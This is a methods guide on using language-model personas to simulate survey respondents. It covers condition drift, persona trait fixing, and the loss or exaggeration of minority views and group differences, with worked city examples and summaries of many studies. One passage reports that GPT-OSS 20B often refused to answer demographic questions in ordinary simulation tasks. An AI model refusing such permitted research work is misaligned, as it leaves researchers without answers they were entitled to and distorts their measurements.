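The total variation distance between the two sets of answers about car ownership, half the sum of the absolute differences, is

½ (|0.60 − 0.75| + |0.40 − 0.25|) = 0.15.

Some of this may be chance, so Kutzner and colleagues want researchers to measure how much two runs of the same condition differ before interpreting any difference between conditions. The researcher can run the air message twice with the same personas and the same number of answers, calculate the distance between the runs, and repeat this perhaps 20 times.

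For a yes-or-no question, a formula gives a good approximation. If a share p of all answers is "yes" and there are n answers per condition, the difference between two runs has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

The average distance from chance alone is about 0.8 times this figure, and only one distance in 20 exceeds 1.96 times it. With p at 67.5%, the average of 60% and 75%, this gives:

| Answers per condition | Average distance by chance | Exceeded by chance one time in 20 |
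|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With 100 answers per condition, a distance of 0.15 is probably real drift, since chance would produce one that large only about one time in 40. With 30 answers, the same distance is no evidence of drift. The formula slightly overstates the noise when the same personas answer in both conditions, so running the same message twice is a better test. A researcher who checks nine independent controls, each with a one-in-20 limit, has more than a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

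Averaging over personas doesn't remove this problem. Lin and colleagues calculated a distance for each persona and then averaged them. If each persona answers 30 times per condition, the average distance for a question like car ownership will be about 0.10 even without drift, however many personas there are, so the measured average has to be compared with 0.10 rather than zero.

If the provider exposes the model's probabilities, the researcher can compare them directly and avoid sampling noise altogether.

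### Fixing the traits and running the experiment again

Once the controls reveal drift, the obvious remedy is to put the missing traits into the persona, so that the model no longer has to guess them. Lin and colleagues do this in a loop. For the city it would look like this:

1. Give every persona both messages several times. In separate copies of each conversation, ask the main question, the control questions and questions about a few traits that might matter, such as car ownership.
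2. Calculate the total variation distance on the controls for each persona, and average it over all personas.
3. Stop if the average is below a limit set in advance. The limit has to be above the distance expected from chance, or the loop may never end.
4. Otherwise, pick one of each persona's answers about the new traits at random, drawing equally from both conditions, and add it to the persona.
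5. Start again from step 1 with the longer personas and without the earlier conversations.

Drawing from both conditions gives a mix of people that falls between the two mixes the messages produced. In the example, 67.5% of the residents would own a car whichever message they read. Support would be 59.75% after the air message and 64.75% after the shuttle message, revealing the 5-point effect.

Real figures, where they exist, are a better source than the model. If the census shows that 58% of residents own a car, the researcher can make 58% of the personas car owners. If the personas are based on real participants, the researcher can use each participant's own answer.

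A trait specified in the persona can't also serve as a control, because the model can just repeat it. The researcher therefore needs one list of traits to fix in the persona and another of traits to check.

### What happened in the DeepMind experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the loop on six models: two versions of Qwen3 30B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. Every persona began with only an age and a sex. Most models played 100 personas with 30 trials each. Gemini played only ten with five each, so its results are much less precise.

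In the survey task, the simulated respondents read a statement favouring either strict border security or a more relaxed approach. They then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. In the other two tasks, they asked an AI agent for a book or film. The agent praised or criticised a particular title, and after several turns the respondents rated how likely they were to read or watch it.

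For most models, the controls differed substantially between conditions before any traits were added. Only GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 4B showed very little drift in the film task. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring a coherent person from the context. That is plausible, but Gemma 3 4B had by far the largest drift in the survey task.

They then added traits two at a time, starting with region and income, then education and marital status. In the survey task, these general traits at first increased drift for several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Religion and religious attendance reduced it in many models, and questions written for the task, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it further.

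The method was less reliable in conversations. Drift fell clearly for Gemma 4 31B with both books and films, but hardly changed for GPT-OSS 20B. In some tasks, GPT-OSS also often refused to answer demographic questions. If most answers in both conditions are refusals, the distance will be small whether or not there is drift, so researchers should report the refusal rate alongside the distance.

The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. The later estimates could still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues did not compare them with effects among real people.

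Some of the survey questions also make the results harder to interpret. One control question was how much of a priority dealing with terrorism should be, and one of the two statements mentioned national security. Real people might give terrorism a higher priority after reading that statement, so a difference on this question isn't necessarily drift.

### Choosing which traits to fix

A more serious mistake is to fix something that the message is supposed to change. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, warn that this blocks the effect the researcher wants to measure. If the air message works by making people worry about pollution, giving each persona a fixed level of worry would make the message look ineffective. In the survey task, Lin and colleagues fixed traits including whether the person believed US borders were secure, which a statement about border security could easily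 influence. Their estimates may therefore have changed partly because the longer personas suppressed a real effect. It is safest to fix only facts settled before the experiment began.

Adding too many traits can also make the answers less realistic. Gui and Toubia compared simulated purchases with those of people whose traits they knew from the Twin-2K-500 data. The error is the average gap between the simulated and the real share of buyers:

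| Traits in the persona | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic traits | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 traits, including risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 traits, including environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 traits, including personality | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant trait cut the error by more than half, but adding the next 15 brought most of it back. Gui and Toubia think the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they included the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost the same or less, whereas many real shoppers would never look at the other price. They added the traits in only one order, so the results don't show whether the later traits would have increased the error on their own.

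Fixing a trait also works much better when the persona has a definite position on it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on everyday choices, such as the colour of a phone case, made for users who either liked or disliked risk. Changing the attitude to risk shifted the colour choice by more than 0.15 in at most 3.6% of test cases when the persona stated a clear colour preference, but in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, when the persona stated that the user had no colour preference.

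The models often correctly reported that the user had no preference but still chose differently. A control question about a preference can therefore miss drift that a choice would reveal. Irrelevant details can also distort an experiment. When Ren and colleagues swapped the colour labels on two investment funds, the measured effect of risk attitude changed by 25.5 points on average, even though they had stated in the prompt that the colours were random. The city should therefore keep the layout, length and tone of its two messages as similar as possible.

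### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer a different remedy. They argue that the usual prompt is ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish between a price that a shop chose for its own reasons and one that an experimenter set at random. In causal notation, the researcher wants P(Y | do(D)), the probability of a purchase when the experimenter sets the price to D, but the model may give P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be D.

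Their new prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a certain range and that the customer didn't know this. It reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) also found that describing the experiment was enough to align the models' answers with human ones in this pricing task. In more complex games, where players have to anticipate each other, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

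The new prompt changed the information about the experiment, but it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do. Some of the improvement may have come from this change of role. The researcher can explain that residents receive one of two messages at random without revealing which message the council hopes will win, so describing the experiment does not have to conflict with the advice to hide what the sponsor wants.

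### What the check cannot catch

Stable controls are only weak evidence that the simulated residents are the same people in both conditions, because the drift may affect traits that nobody asked about. Fixing traits in a prompt is also less exact than holding them constant in a statistical analysis. Lin and colleagues found that the loop could change the overall population while making the two conditions more alike, so the researcher should compare the final personas with the census again.

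Even without drift, the simulated residents may react to a message differently from real ones. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play a game without a persona and found that changing the wording and position of one instruction raised cooperation from 0 to 37 of 40 decisions. Nakajima also cites a study by Li and Ji of 11 interventions and 59,508 participants, in which prompts that made simulated answers more realistic did not reliably make the estimated effects more accurate.

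If the loop gives the shuttle message a 5-point advantage, the city has a reason to test that message on people. Kutzner and colleagues suggest recruiting a human sample that matches the personas, then comparing the average effect and the ranking of groups by effect size. If the simulation shows the largest gain among suburban drivers, for example, the human sample should too.

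## Measuring whether minority views are missing

Simulated residents can pass every test described so far and still disagree with each other too little. They may ignore the interviewer's opinion, stay in persona and keep the same traits whichever message they read, while hardly any of them hold a minority view.

### Rare answers and small groups

A minority view can be an answer that few people give, or the opinion of a group that few people belong to. In the city, "don't know" is a rare answer and wheelchair users are a small group, although most wheelchair users may agree with the majority. A silicon sample can get either one right and the other wrong. For example, it could contain the right number of "don't know" answers but be off by 20 points on wheelchair users' support.

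Whether an answer is rare also depends on which population the researcher measures. Closing the centre has 61% support across the city but only 40% in group B, the outer districts, where it is a minority view. The silicon sample shows just 10% support in that group. A researcher who looks only for answers that are rare citywide would miss this loss, because most of the city supports closure.

### Counting the rare answers

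The simplest measure is the share of rare answers that the simulation recovers. The researcher decides in advance what counts as rare, for example any option that fewer than 10% of people choose, and calculates

R = Σ min(hᵢ, sᵢ) / Σ hᵢ,

summed over the rare options, where hᵢ and sᵢ are the shares of people and of simulated respondents who chose option i. Taking the smaller of the two shares prevents a surplus of one rare answer from making up for the loss of another.

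Suppose the city also asks a question with five options:

| What should the city do with the centre? | People | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Close it to cars every day | 52% | 61% |
| Leave it open | 31% | 36% |
| Close it at weekends only | 9% | 3% |
| Charge cars to enter | 5% | 0% |
| Don't know | 3% | 0% |

The last three options are rare and together account for 17% of the human answers. The simulation recovers 3 of those 17 points, or 18%. The total variation distance is only 0.14, so a reader who saw only that figure could easily miss the loss of about four-fifths of the rare answers.

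The same calculation also works within a single group. In group A, 30% of people oppose closing the centre but 5% of simulated residents do, so the simulation recovers 17% of the dissent. In group B, it recovers 10 of the 40 percentage points of dissent, or 25%.

A small silicon sample can lack a rare answer by chance. If 3% of people say "don't know", even a perfect simulation of 100 people would contain no such answer about one time in 20, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. With 300 simulated respondents, this would happen about once in 9,000 runs.

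FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a test by Morris and Verasight in which even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. Researchers who drop "don't know" answers before comparing the simulated and human samples would miss this loss.

### How much people in the same group differ

The variance ratio needs numbers, so it does not suit a question such as whether residents travel by bus, tram, bicycle or car. Entropy works for any set of options:

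H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share who chose option i. It is 0 if everybody gives the same answer and highest if all the options are equally popular, which for a yes-or-no question gives a value of 1. For the car-free centre, the figures are:

| Entropy | People | Silicon sample |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Group B | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Whole city | 0.96 | 0.89 |

As with the variance ratio, the loss is clear only within the groups, where group A loses two-thirds of its entropy and group B about half. The human and simulated samples should be the same size, because small samples often miss rare options by chance. This makes their entropy too low.

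Simulated respondents can be too alike even when they are useful in other ways. In a preregistered test on 22 candidate survey questions, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that ranking the questions by average answer gave a similar order for simulated respondents and for people, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do.

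### How much of the disagreement the group explains

Low variance within groups is only half of the problem in the city. To see the other half, the researcher splits the total variance of the answers into a part within groups and a part between them. If w is a group's share of the population, q is support in that group and p is support overall, then

p(1 − p) = Σ w q(1 − q) + Σ w (q − p)²,

where both sums run over the groups. The first sum is the variance within groups, meaning disagreement among people in the same group. The second is the variance between groups, which comes from differences in their average support.

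For the human residents, the variance within groups is

0.7 × 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.2190,

and the variance between groups is

0.7 × (0.70 − 0.61)² + 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.61)² = 0.0189.

For the silicon sample, the corresponding sums are

0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0603

and

0.7 × (0.95 − 0.695)² + 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.695)² = 0.1517.

| | People | Silicon sample |
|---|---|---|
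| Variance within groups | 0.2190 | 0.0603 |
| Variance between groups | 0.0189 | 0.1517 |
| Total variance | 0.2379 | 0.2120 |
| Share explained by group | 7.9% | 71.6% |

Group membership explains 7.9% of the variance in opinion among people, but 71.6% in the simulation. Compared with the human data, the simulation has almost three-quarters less variance within groups and eight times as much between them. It therefore makes each group look too uniform and too different from the other.

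The total variance hides this because the two errors nearly cancel out. The topline also hides it, because it is only 8.5 points off even though opposition in group A has fallen from 30% to 5%.

Statisticians call the explained share η² (eta-squared). Subtracting the human value from the simulated one gives a measure of over-determination, here 0.716 − 0.079, or about 0.64. For options without a natural order, Cramér's V measures how strongly group and answer are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With two groups and a yes-or-no question, V is the square root of η², so here it is 0.28 among people and 0.85 in the simulation.

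A higher η² does not always mean that the simulation exaggerates the gap between groups. Suppose residents rate the plan from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.4 in group A and 2.8 in group B, and the simulation reproduces both averages exactly. If the standard deviation within each group falls from 1.2 to 0.6, η² rises from 5% to 17% although the gap is unchanged. Reporting the variance within and between groups separately shows which of the two changed.

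### Do the group estimates beat the topline?

Each group's error needs a baseline, because an error of 10 points may be good for one question and poor for another. A simple baseline uses the topline as the estimate for every group. In the city, that estimate is 61% support, which is 9 points too low for group A and 21 points too high for group B. The silicon sample does worse than this baseline, with errors of 25 and 30 points.

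This comparison is slightly unfair, since the 61% comes from a human poll that the model has not seen. But the silicon sample's group estimates are also less accurate than its own topline. Using the topline of 69.5% for both groups would give errors of 0.5 and 29.5 points, so a council with no poll would do better to ignore the simulated breakdown.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer questions from ten US and Canadian surveys on seven subjects, from health to crime, and compared the results with the answers of real groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models' estimates for these groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

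*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures the value of the topline by how many interviews with a group's members would be equally informative about that group. On 36 opinion questions from the General Social Survey, the topline was as informative as 36 interviews. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in newer polls, it was only as informative as 11, presumably because parties differ more from the average than most groups do. A simulated estimate for a group must therefore be more informative than a few dozen interviews to add anything to a published topline.

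### Evidence that models exaggerate group differences

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured over-determination using 10 questions from the General Social Survey, answered by 14,704 Americans between 2016 and 2024, and 16 from the World Values Survey, answered by 91,774 people in 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B played about 100 of these people per question. The personas contained only demographic traits, which for Americans included political views and party.

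Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulations. Among real Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, political views explained about 10% of the variance among people and 60% to 69% in the models.

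Those are extreme cases. The median excess was 3 to 10 percentage points on the American questions, depending on the model and answer format, and 3 to 14 on the international ones, leaving out runs with many unusable answers.

Some of that smaller excess may come from the size of the simulated samples. The averages of small groups differ by chance, so a trait with no effect still appears to explain some of the variance. With k groups and n people, the expected share is (k − 1)/(n − 1). For seven political categories and 100 simulated people, it is 6/99, or about 6%. Chen and colleagues calculated the human shares from the full surveys, where this effect is negligible. Chance could account for much of a typical excess of 3 to 10 points, but not for 67%. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating η² from human and simulated samples of equal size.

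The same caution applies to the gap between the highest and lowest group, which matters to anyone choosing whom to target. In the single-answer runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. The model also got the most extreme group wrong in 50% and 72% of cases, respectively. But if 100 people are divided evenly among seven groups, chance alone produces a gap of about 35 points on an evenly split question. Some individual gaps are too large for chance to explain. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 in the simulation.

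The toplines did not show the loss of minority views. When models stated a probability for each option, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human topline (0 means identical) was as low as 0.011 on the American questions.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with conventional methods of predicting individual answers:

| Method | Correct, General Social Survey | Correct, World Values Survey |
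|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 39–40% |
| Best language model | 58.9% | 28% |

No model predicted individuals' answers better than the lookup baseline, a table of group majorities. On the American questions, a logistic regression on the same demographic traits did better still, at 62.2%, although the best model narrowly beat a random forest, at 58.3%. The conventional methods had an advantage because they had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. The models also greatly overstated how much group membership determines a person's answers.

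Models similarly exaggerate differences between parties. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared simulated and real answers to 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of 17,673 Americans. They placed real and simulated respondents on a single political scale based on all their answers. Simulated opinion was more polarised than real opinion for 26 of the 27 models, by 94% for GPT-5 mini and by more than 250% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shor and colleagues note that Bisbee and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT overestimated political polarisation.

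### Evidence that models shrink group differences

Other results suggest the opposite. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) had eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, predict real people's survey answers from each person's demographic profile and eight of their earlier answers. Answers to 63 questions about economic inequality came from 1,000 members of Pew Research Center's panel, and answers to 27 questions about national identity and citizenship came from 1,513 Americans in the International Social Survey Programme.

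The analysis covered 1,281 differences between groups in the Pew data and 1,268 in the other survey, all of at least 5 points among human respondents, after excluding those that could be due to chance. In both surveys, the median simulated difference was about a fifth of the human one. For comparison, a regression fitted to other people's answers recovered 74% of the differences in the Pew data and 55% in the other survey.

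The loss depended heavily on the subject of the question. In the Pew data, Wang and colleagues separated people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, from their attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality:

| Real group differences reproduced | Language models (median) | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances (474 differences) | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes (807 differences) | 22% | 77% |

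Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race. The median simulated difference in attitude between religious groups was zero.

The models also reversed some differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' simulated answers, atheists were more likely to say so. About one in nine of the differences that the models produced were reversed. An average error can hide these reversals. For example, adding the profile reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average error on group differences by 1.9 points but reversed 104 more of them. Researchers should therefore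 count separately how many known differences a simulation reproduces, misses and reverses.

The choice of models probably explains part of the shrinkage. The small models' overall answer distributions were far from the human ones, with total variation distances of 0.22 to 0.51 before the profile was added, and adding it helped little. If almost every simulated person chooses the same answer, two groups cannot differ by much. Larger models reproduced more of the group differences. The best ones, open or commercial, reached about 60% in the Pew data, still well below the regression's 82%, so the weakness of the small models doesn't fully explain the shrinkage.

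### Flattening, stereotyping or both

Researchers use "flattening" to mean two things. According to a separate paper by Wang and colleagues, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) use it to mean portraying a group as more uniform than it is. The separate paper itself uses it to mean shrinking the differences between groups towards zero. Stereotyping here means over-determination, where group membership predicts people's answers more strongly than it should. A simulation can therefore flatten groups in the first sense while stereotyping them, as the silicon sample does in the city.

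The table compares it with two other possible simulations. The variance within groups is relative to the human value.

| | Group A in favour | Group B in favour | Gap | Variance within groups | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 1 | 7.9% |
| Stereotyped | 95% | 10% | 85 points | 0.28 | 71.6% |
| Everyone alike | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.41 | 0% |
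| Blurred | 63% | 57% | 6 points | 1.08 | 0.3% |

The stereotyped and everyone-alike simulations both lose disagreement within groups. The blurred simulation keeps plenty of disagreement but makes it look unrelated to where people live. Its topline of 61.2% is also almost exactly right. A researcher who checked only η² could not tell the blurred simulation from the everyone-alike one, although only the everyone-alike one lacks dissenters.

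Even with the terms clarified, the studies disagree about whether gaps between groups grow or shrink. Part of the disagreement comes from which gaps the researchers counted. A model that put a 15-point gap between two groups on every question would seem to shrink the difference where people differ by 40 points and exaggerate it fivefold where they differ by 3. Wang and colleagues left out pairs of groups that hardly differ, so their main figures cannot include invented differences. Chen and colleagues included such pairs, for which even a modest simulated gap is many times the human one.

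Whether models compress or exaggerate differences between groups also depends on the topic. Ratto found both errors in the same models, and the models rarely identified which groups differed most. They also distorted the same groups in different ways, sometimes on the same question. The study is the best available evidence against treating either error as the general rule, because it covered seven topics with the same method.

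Ratto found that the models erased group differences in reported access to services and other aspects of people's lives, while sharpening other differences by education, sex and race. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, real city residents kept their windows open for longer than people in the surrounding county, with a coefficient of 0.41, but the simulated coefficient was only 0.07. On the same question, simulated Black respondents kept their windows open for less time than simulated White respondents (−0.41), while the real difference was small and in the opposite direction (0.11).

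Ratto's result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models reproduce differences in circumstances better than differences in attitudes. A likely explanation is that savings and debts follow closely from the income and age in the profile, while how easily people can see a doctor, or whether they sleep with the window open, depends on local conditions that a profile rarely mentions.

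Pew Research Center's own test is hard to fit into this pattern. Pew gave a model each panel member's profile and earlier answers, much as Wang and colleagues did, yet Smith reports that the model exaggerated differences between groups. The models and questions differed, and either could explain the conflicting results.

A researcher can settle the matter for one study by listing the gaps on all the questions that people have already answered. In the city, the list might look like this:

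| Question | Gap between A and B, people | Gap, simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Close the centre to cars | 30 points | 85 points |
| Raise parking charges | 25 points | 60 points |
| Trust the council | 3 points | 28 points |
| Satisfied with local buses | 35 points | 4 points |

The simulation exaggerates the first two differences, creates a third where none exists, and almost eliminates the fourth. On average, the simulated gaps are about twice as large as they should be, but that describes at most one question, parking charges. The selection should include both questions on which the groups agree and questions on which they differ widely, or the result will depend on which questions were chosen.

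### Is the model using the person or the label?

A digital twin may reproduce known differences between groups while using little of the information it has about the individual. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping each person's eight earlier answers in the prompt but replacing their profile with that of another, randomly chosen person. They grouped the new answers both by the profile in the prompt and by the real traits of the person who gave the eight answers.

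In the Pew data, grouping the simulated answers by the borrowed profile reproduced 36% of the real differences, compared with 12% when grouping by the person's own traits. The effect was clearest for income. People earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own investments outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The simulated answers for these two income groups differed by 51 points when grouped by borrowed income, but by only 2 points when grouped by the person's actual income.

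Some of this is inevitable, since a borrowed profile is false and will mislead any method that uses it. The regression also followed the borrowed profiles, but it got more from the earlier answers than the models did, reproducing 27% of the differences when people were grouped by their own traits, so the models could have learned more about each person.

In the city example, the researcher could create twins of group A residents that differ only in having an address in an outer district. If support drops from 95% to nearly 10%, the address determines the answer almost alone. A resident who has just said that she cycles everywhere and hates traffic would then oppose the plan because of her postcode.

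The address swap can also expose effects that have no basis in human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed individual demographic fields in this way and found that the models reacted to every field they received. A researcher who sees simulated answers change with marital status, for example, should check whether married and single people differ on the question.

### Which groups come out worst

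Researchers have known for several years that models represent some groups better than others. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found particularly large mismatches for older adults, Mormons and widowed people, according to Shor and colleagues. In Ratto's ten surveys, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Models can simulate large groups poorly too. Shor and colleagues compared errors by party and found that every model in that comparison had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the median error was 33 points for Republicans and 20 for Democrats. Republicans also fared poorly in the Pew Research Center surveys that Smith describes.

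Simulated respondents would be most valuable for groups that pollsters struggle to reach, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy deteriorates substantially for such rarer groups, but their detailed results, which come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, give a more complicated picture:

| Group | People in the survey | Average error | Issues with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
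| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |

The average error was no worse for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. Both errors were very large, so party seems to matter more here than the rarity of the group. But the model did much worse at identifying which side most Black Republicans were on, getting only 15 of the 30 issues right, the number expected by chance.

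That second measure can exaggerate the failure. An error of 3 points puts the majority on the wrong side when a group is split 52 to 48, but even an error of 29 points doesn't when the split is 80 to 20. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points on an evenly split issue, so even the human majority is uncertain on some questions. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. The figures are a good reason to test small groups separately, but they are weak evidence of how badly current models simulate them.

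For a small group, the researcher should report the average error, the majority answer and the number of people in the human sample. If the city poll includes only 40 wheelchair users, its margin of error for them is about 15 points, so it can reveal only large errors in the simulated answers. The city would have to interview about 400 wheelchair users to reduce the margin to 5 points.

### Opinions that fit together too well

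A silicon sample can get every question right and still lose minority views, because some of them are unusual combinations of common answers. A resident may want the centre closed to cars but oppose higher parking charges. Suppose the simulation matches the human toplines on both questions exactly:

| | People | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| For closure and for higher charges | 38% | 48% |
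| For closure, against higher charges | 23% | 13% |
| Against closure, for higher charges | 12% | 2% |
| Against both | 27% | 37% |

In both the real and simulated samples, 61% support closure and 50% support higher parking charges. However, residents who support one measure and oppose the other make up 35% of the real sample and 15% of the simulated one. The correlation between the two answers is 0.31 in the real sample and 0.72 in the simulation. A council relying on the simulation would see two opposing camps and overlook the residents who might accept a closure if parking stayed cheap.

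Checking one question at a time cannot detect this. The researcher has to calculate the correlation between each pair of related questions in the human sample and compare it with the same correlation in the simulation. Repeating the calculation within each group helps, because exaggerated differences between groups also raise correlations.

Several recent studies have found such excessive consistency. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites one study in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too strongly correlated, and another in which models answered "too consistently". It also cites Williams and colleagues, who could not reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey with personas or with additional training. *Plausible but Not Valid* found the same excessive consistency in its simulated Lithuanian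 employees and warns that this leads researchers to overestimate effects. If simulated employees almost always hold both of two attitudes or neither, one attitude can appear to cause the other, even when the two are only loosely related among real employees.

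## Choosing personas, models and answer formats that keep minority views

The city's silicon sample has 65 dissenters per 1,000 residents instead of 330. The number of dissenters a simulation loses depends on what the personas contain, which model plays them and the answer format. The researcher can change all three before asking the first question.

### Personas that a model writes

The city knows from the census how old its residents are and where they live, but not who enjoys driving or distrusts the council. It could have a language model fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on about a million personas in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They started from four census facts (age, sex, race and state) and had six open models add to them. In one version the models added measurable facts such as income and occupation, in another they also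 added subjective traits such as political affiliation, and in a third they wrote a free description.

Simulated US presidential elections moved further from the real results, usually towards the Democrats, as models wrote more of each persona. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote free-form descriptions of people and then voted as them, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The skew remained when a different model played the personas, although one chat model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right. On consumer questions, which had no human answers for comparison, personas with more model-written text more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

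One possible cause is that the descriptions became more positive as the models added detail, often mentioning family, community and pride but rarely hardship.

In the formula from Argyle and colleagues, the researcher supplies the share of each type of person, P(b), and the model supplies only their answers. If the model also writes the personas, it determines those shares too. Suppose 58% of residents own a car, and 50% of car owners and 80% of other residents support the closure, so overall support is 62.6%. If the model makes only 40% of the personas car owners, the simulated survey will show 68% support, even if the answers within each group match those of real residents.

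Model-written text is not always harmful. In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a method that turns a real respondent's demographic facts into a backstory. It brought the answers closer to the human distribution than listing the facts did in four of six combinations of model and survey. The method also guided the model through reasoning steps, which may explain some of the gain. The safest course is to take every trait that could affect the answer from real data and let the model choose, at most, the wording.

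### Interviews and survey answers from real people

Demographic facts alone give a model little basis for answering differently as two 47-year-old suburban women. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much more people's own descriptions of themselves help. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The same people also answered surveys, took part in experiments and answered the questions again two weeks later. The figures below come from the 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5, and replace the original version's relative accuracy of 85%.

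| Source of the answers | Match with people's own answers, General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews and surveys also restored some of the missing disagreement. The standard deviation of the simulated answers rose from 70% of the human figure with demographic facts to 87% with both sources (from about half to three-quarters of the human variance). The average correlation between two questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, still above the 0.12 found among people. Park and colleagues measured spread and correlation across the whole sample, so the city would have to do its own check of the spread within each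 district.

In the digital-twin mega-study, by contrast, hundreds of earlier answers did not make twins significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. The results probably differ because the background information was not equally related to the new questions in the two studies. Park and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but the survey answers in the prompt still came partly from the same survey as the test questions. The interviews directly contained the answer to about one test question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In economic games, which had little to do with either the survey answers or the interviews, the extra information did not help.

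Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Interviewing 300 residents at that rate would cost the city $18,000, and it could ask them about the car-free centre directly in the same interviews. The expense therefore makes sense only if the city will reuse the twins for many questions. Shorter interviews might be enough, since accuracy was still 67.1% after Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript. However, random deletion leaves fragments of every topic, whereas a real 25-minute interview would have to skip some topics.

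### Giving personas stable disagreements

A cheaper approach is to invent the individual differences but control their distribution. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* starts with a demographic and party profile and adds three kinds of random trait: a level of political engagement, ratings of how important six basic values are to the persona, and departures from the party's usual position on particular issues. Highly engaged personas have no such departures, while the least engaged have them on about four issues in five. This follows a long-standing finding that people who pay little attention to politics form their opinions issue by issue.

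For the city, a persona from the inner districts might include this sentence:

> On traffic and parking, your views are noticeably more favourable to drivers than those of most people in your district.

The sentence stays in the persona for every question, so the same resident will tend to dissent again when asked about parking charges. The method then lowers the temperature to make each persona's answers more consistent, and adjusts the results to match human responses overall and within each party.

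Without these additions, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among demographic personas as among people. To measure the improvement, the study compared all the correlations in the simulated and human samples. In the main survey, two human samples differed by 1.10 on this measure. When personas answered about 90% as consistently as people, the new method on Qwen 3.8 27B differed from the human sample by 1.65, and the best alternative tested differed by 2.15. The new method also had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies instead gave no such benefit, so longer personas alone do not explain the gain.

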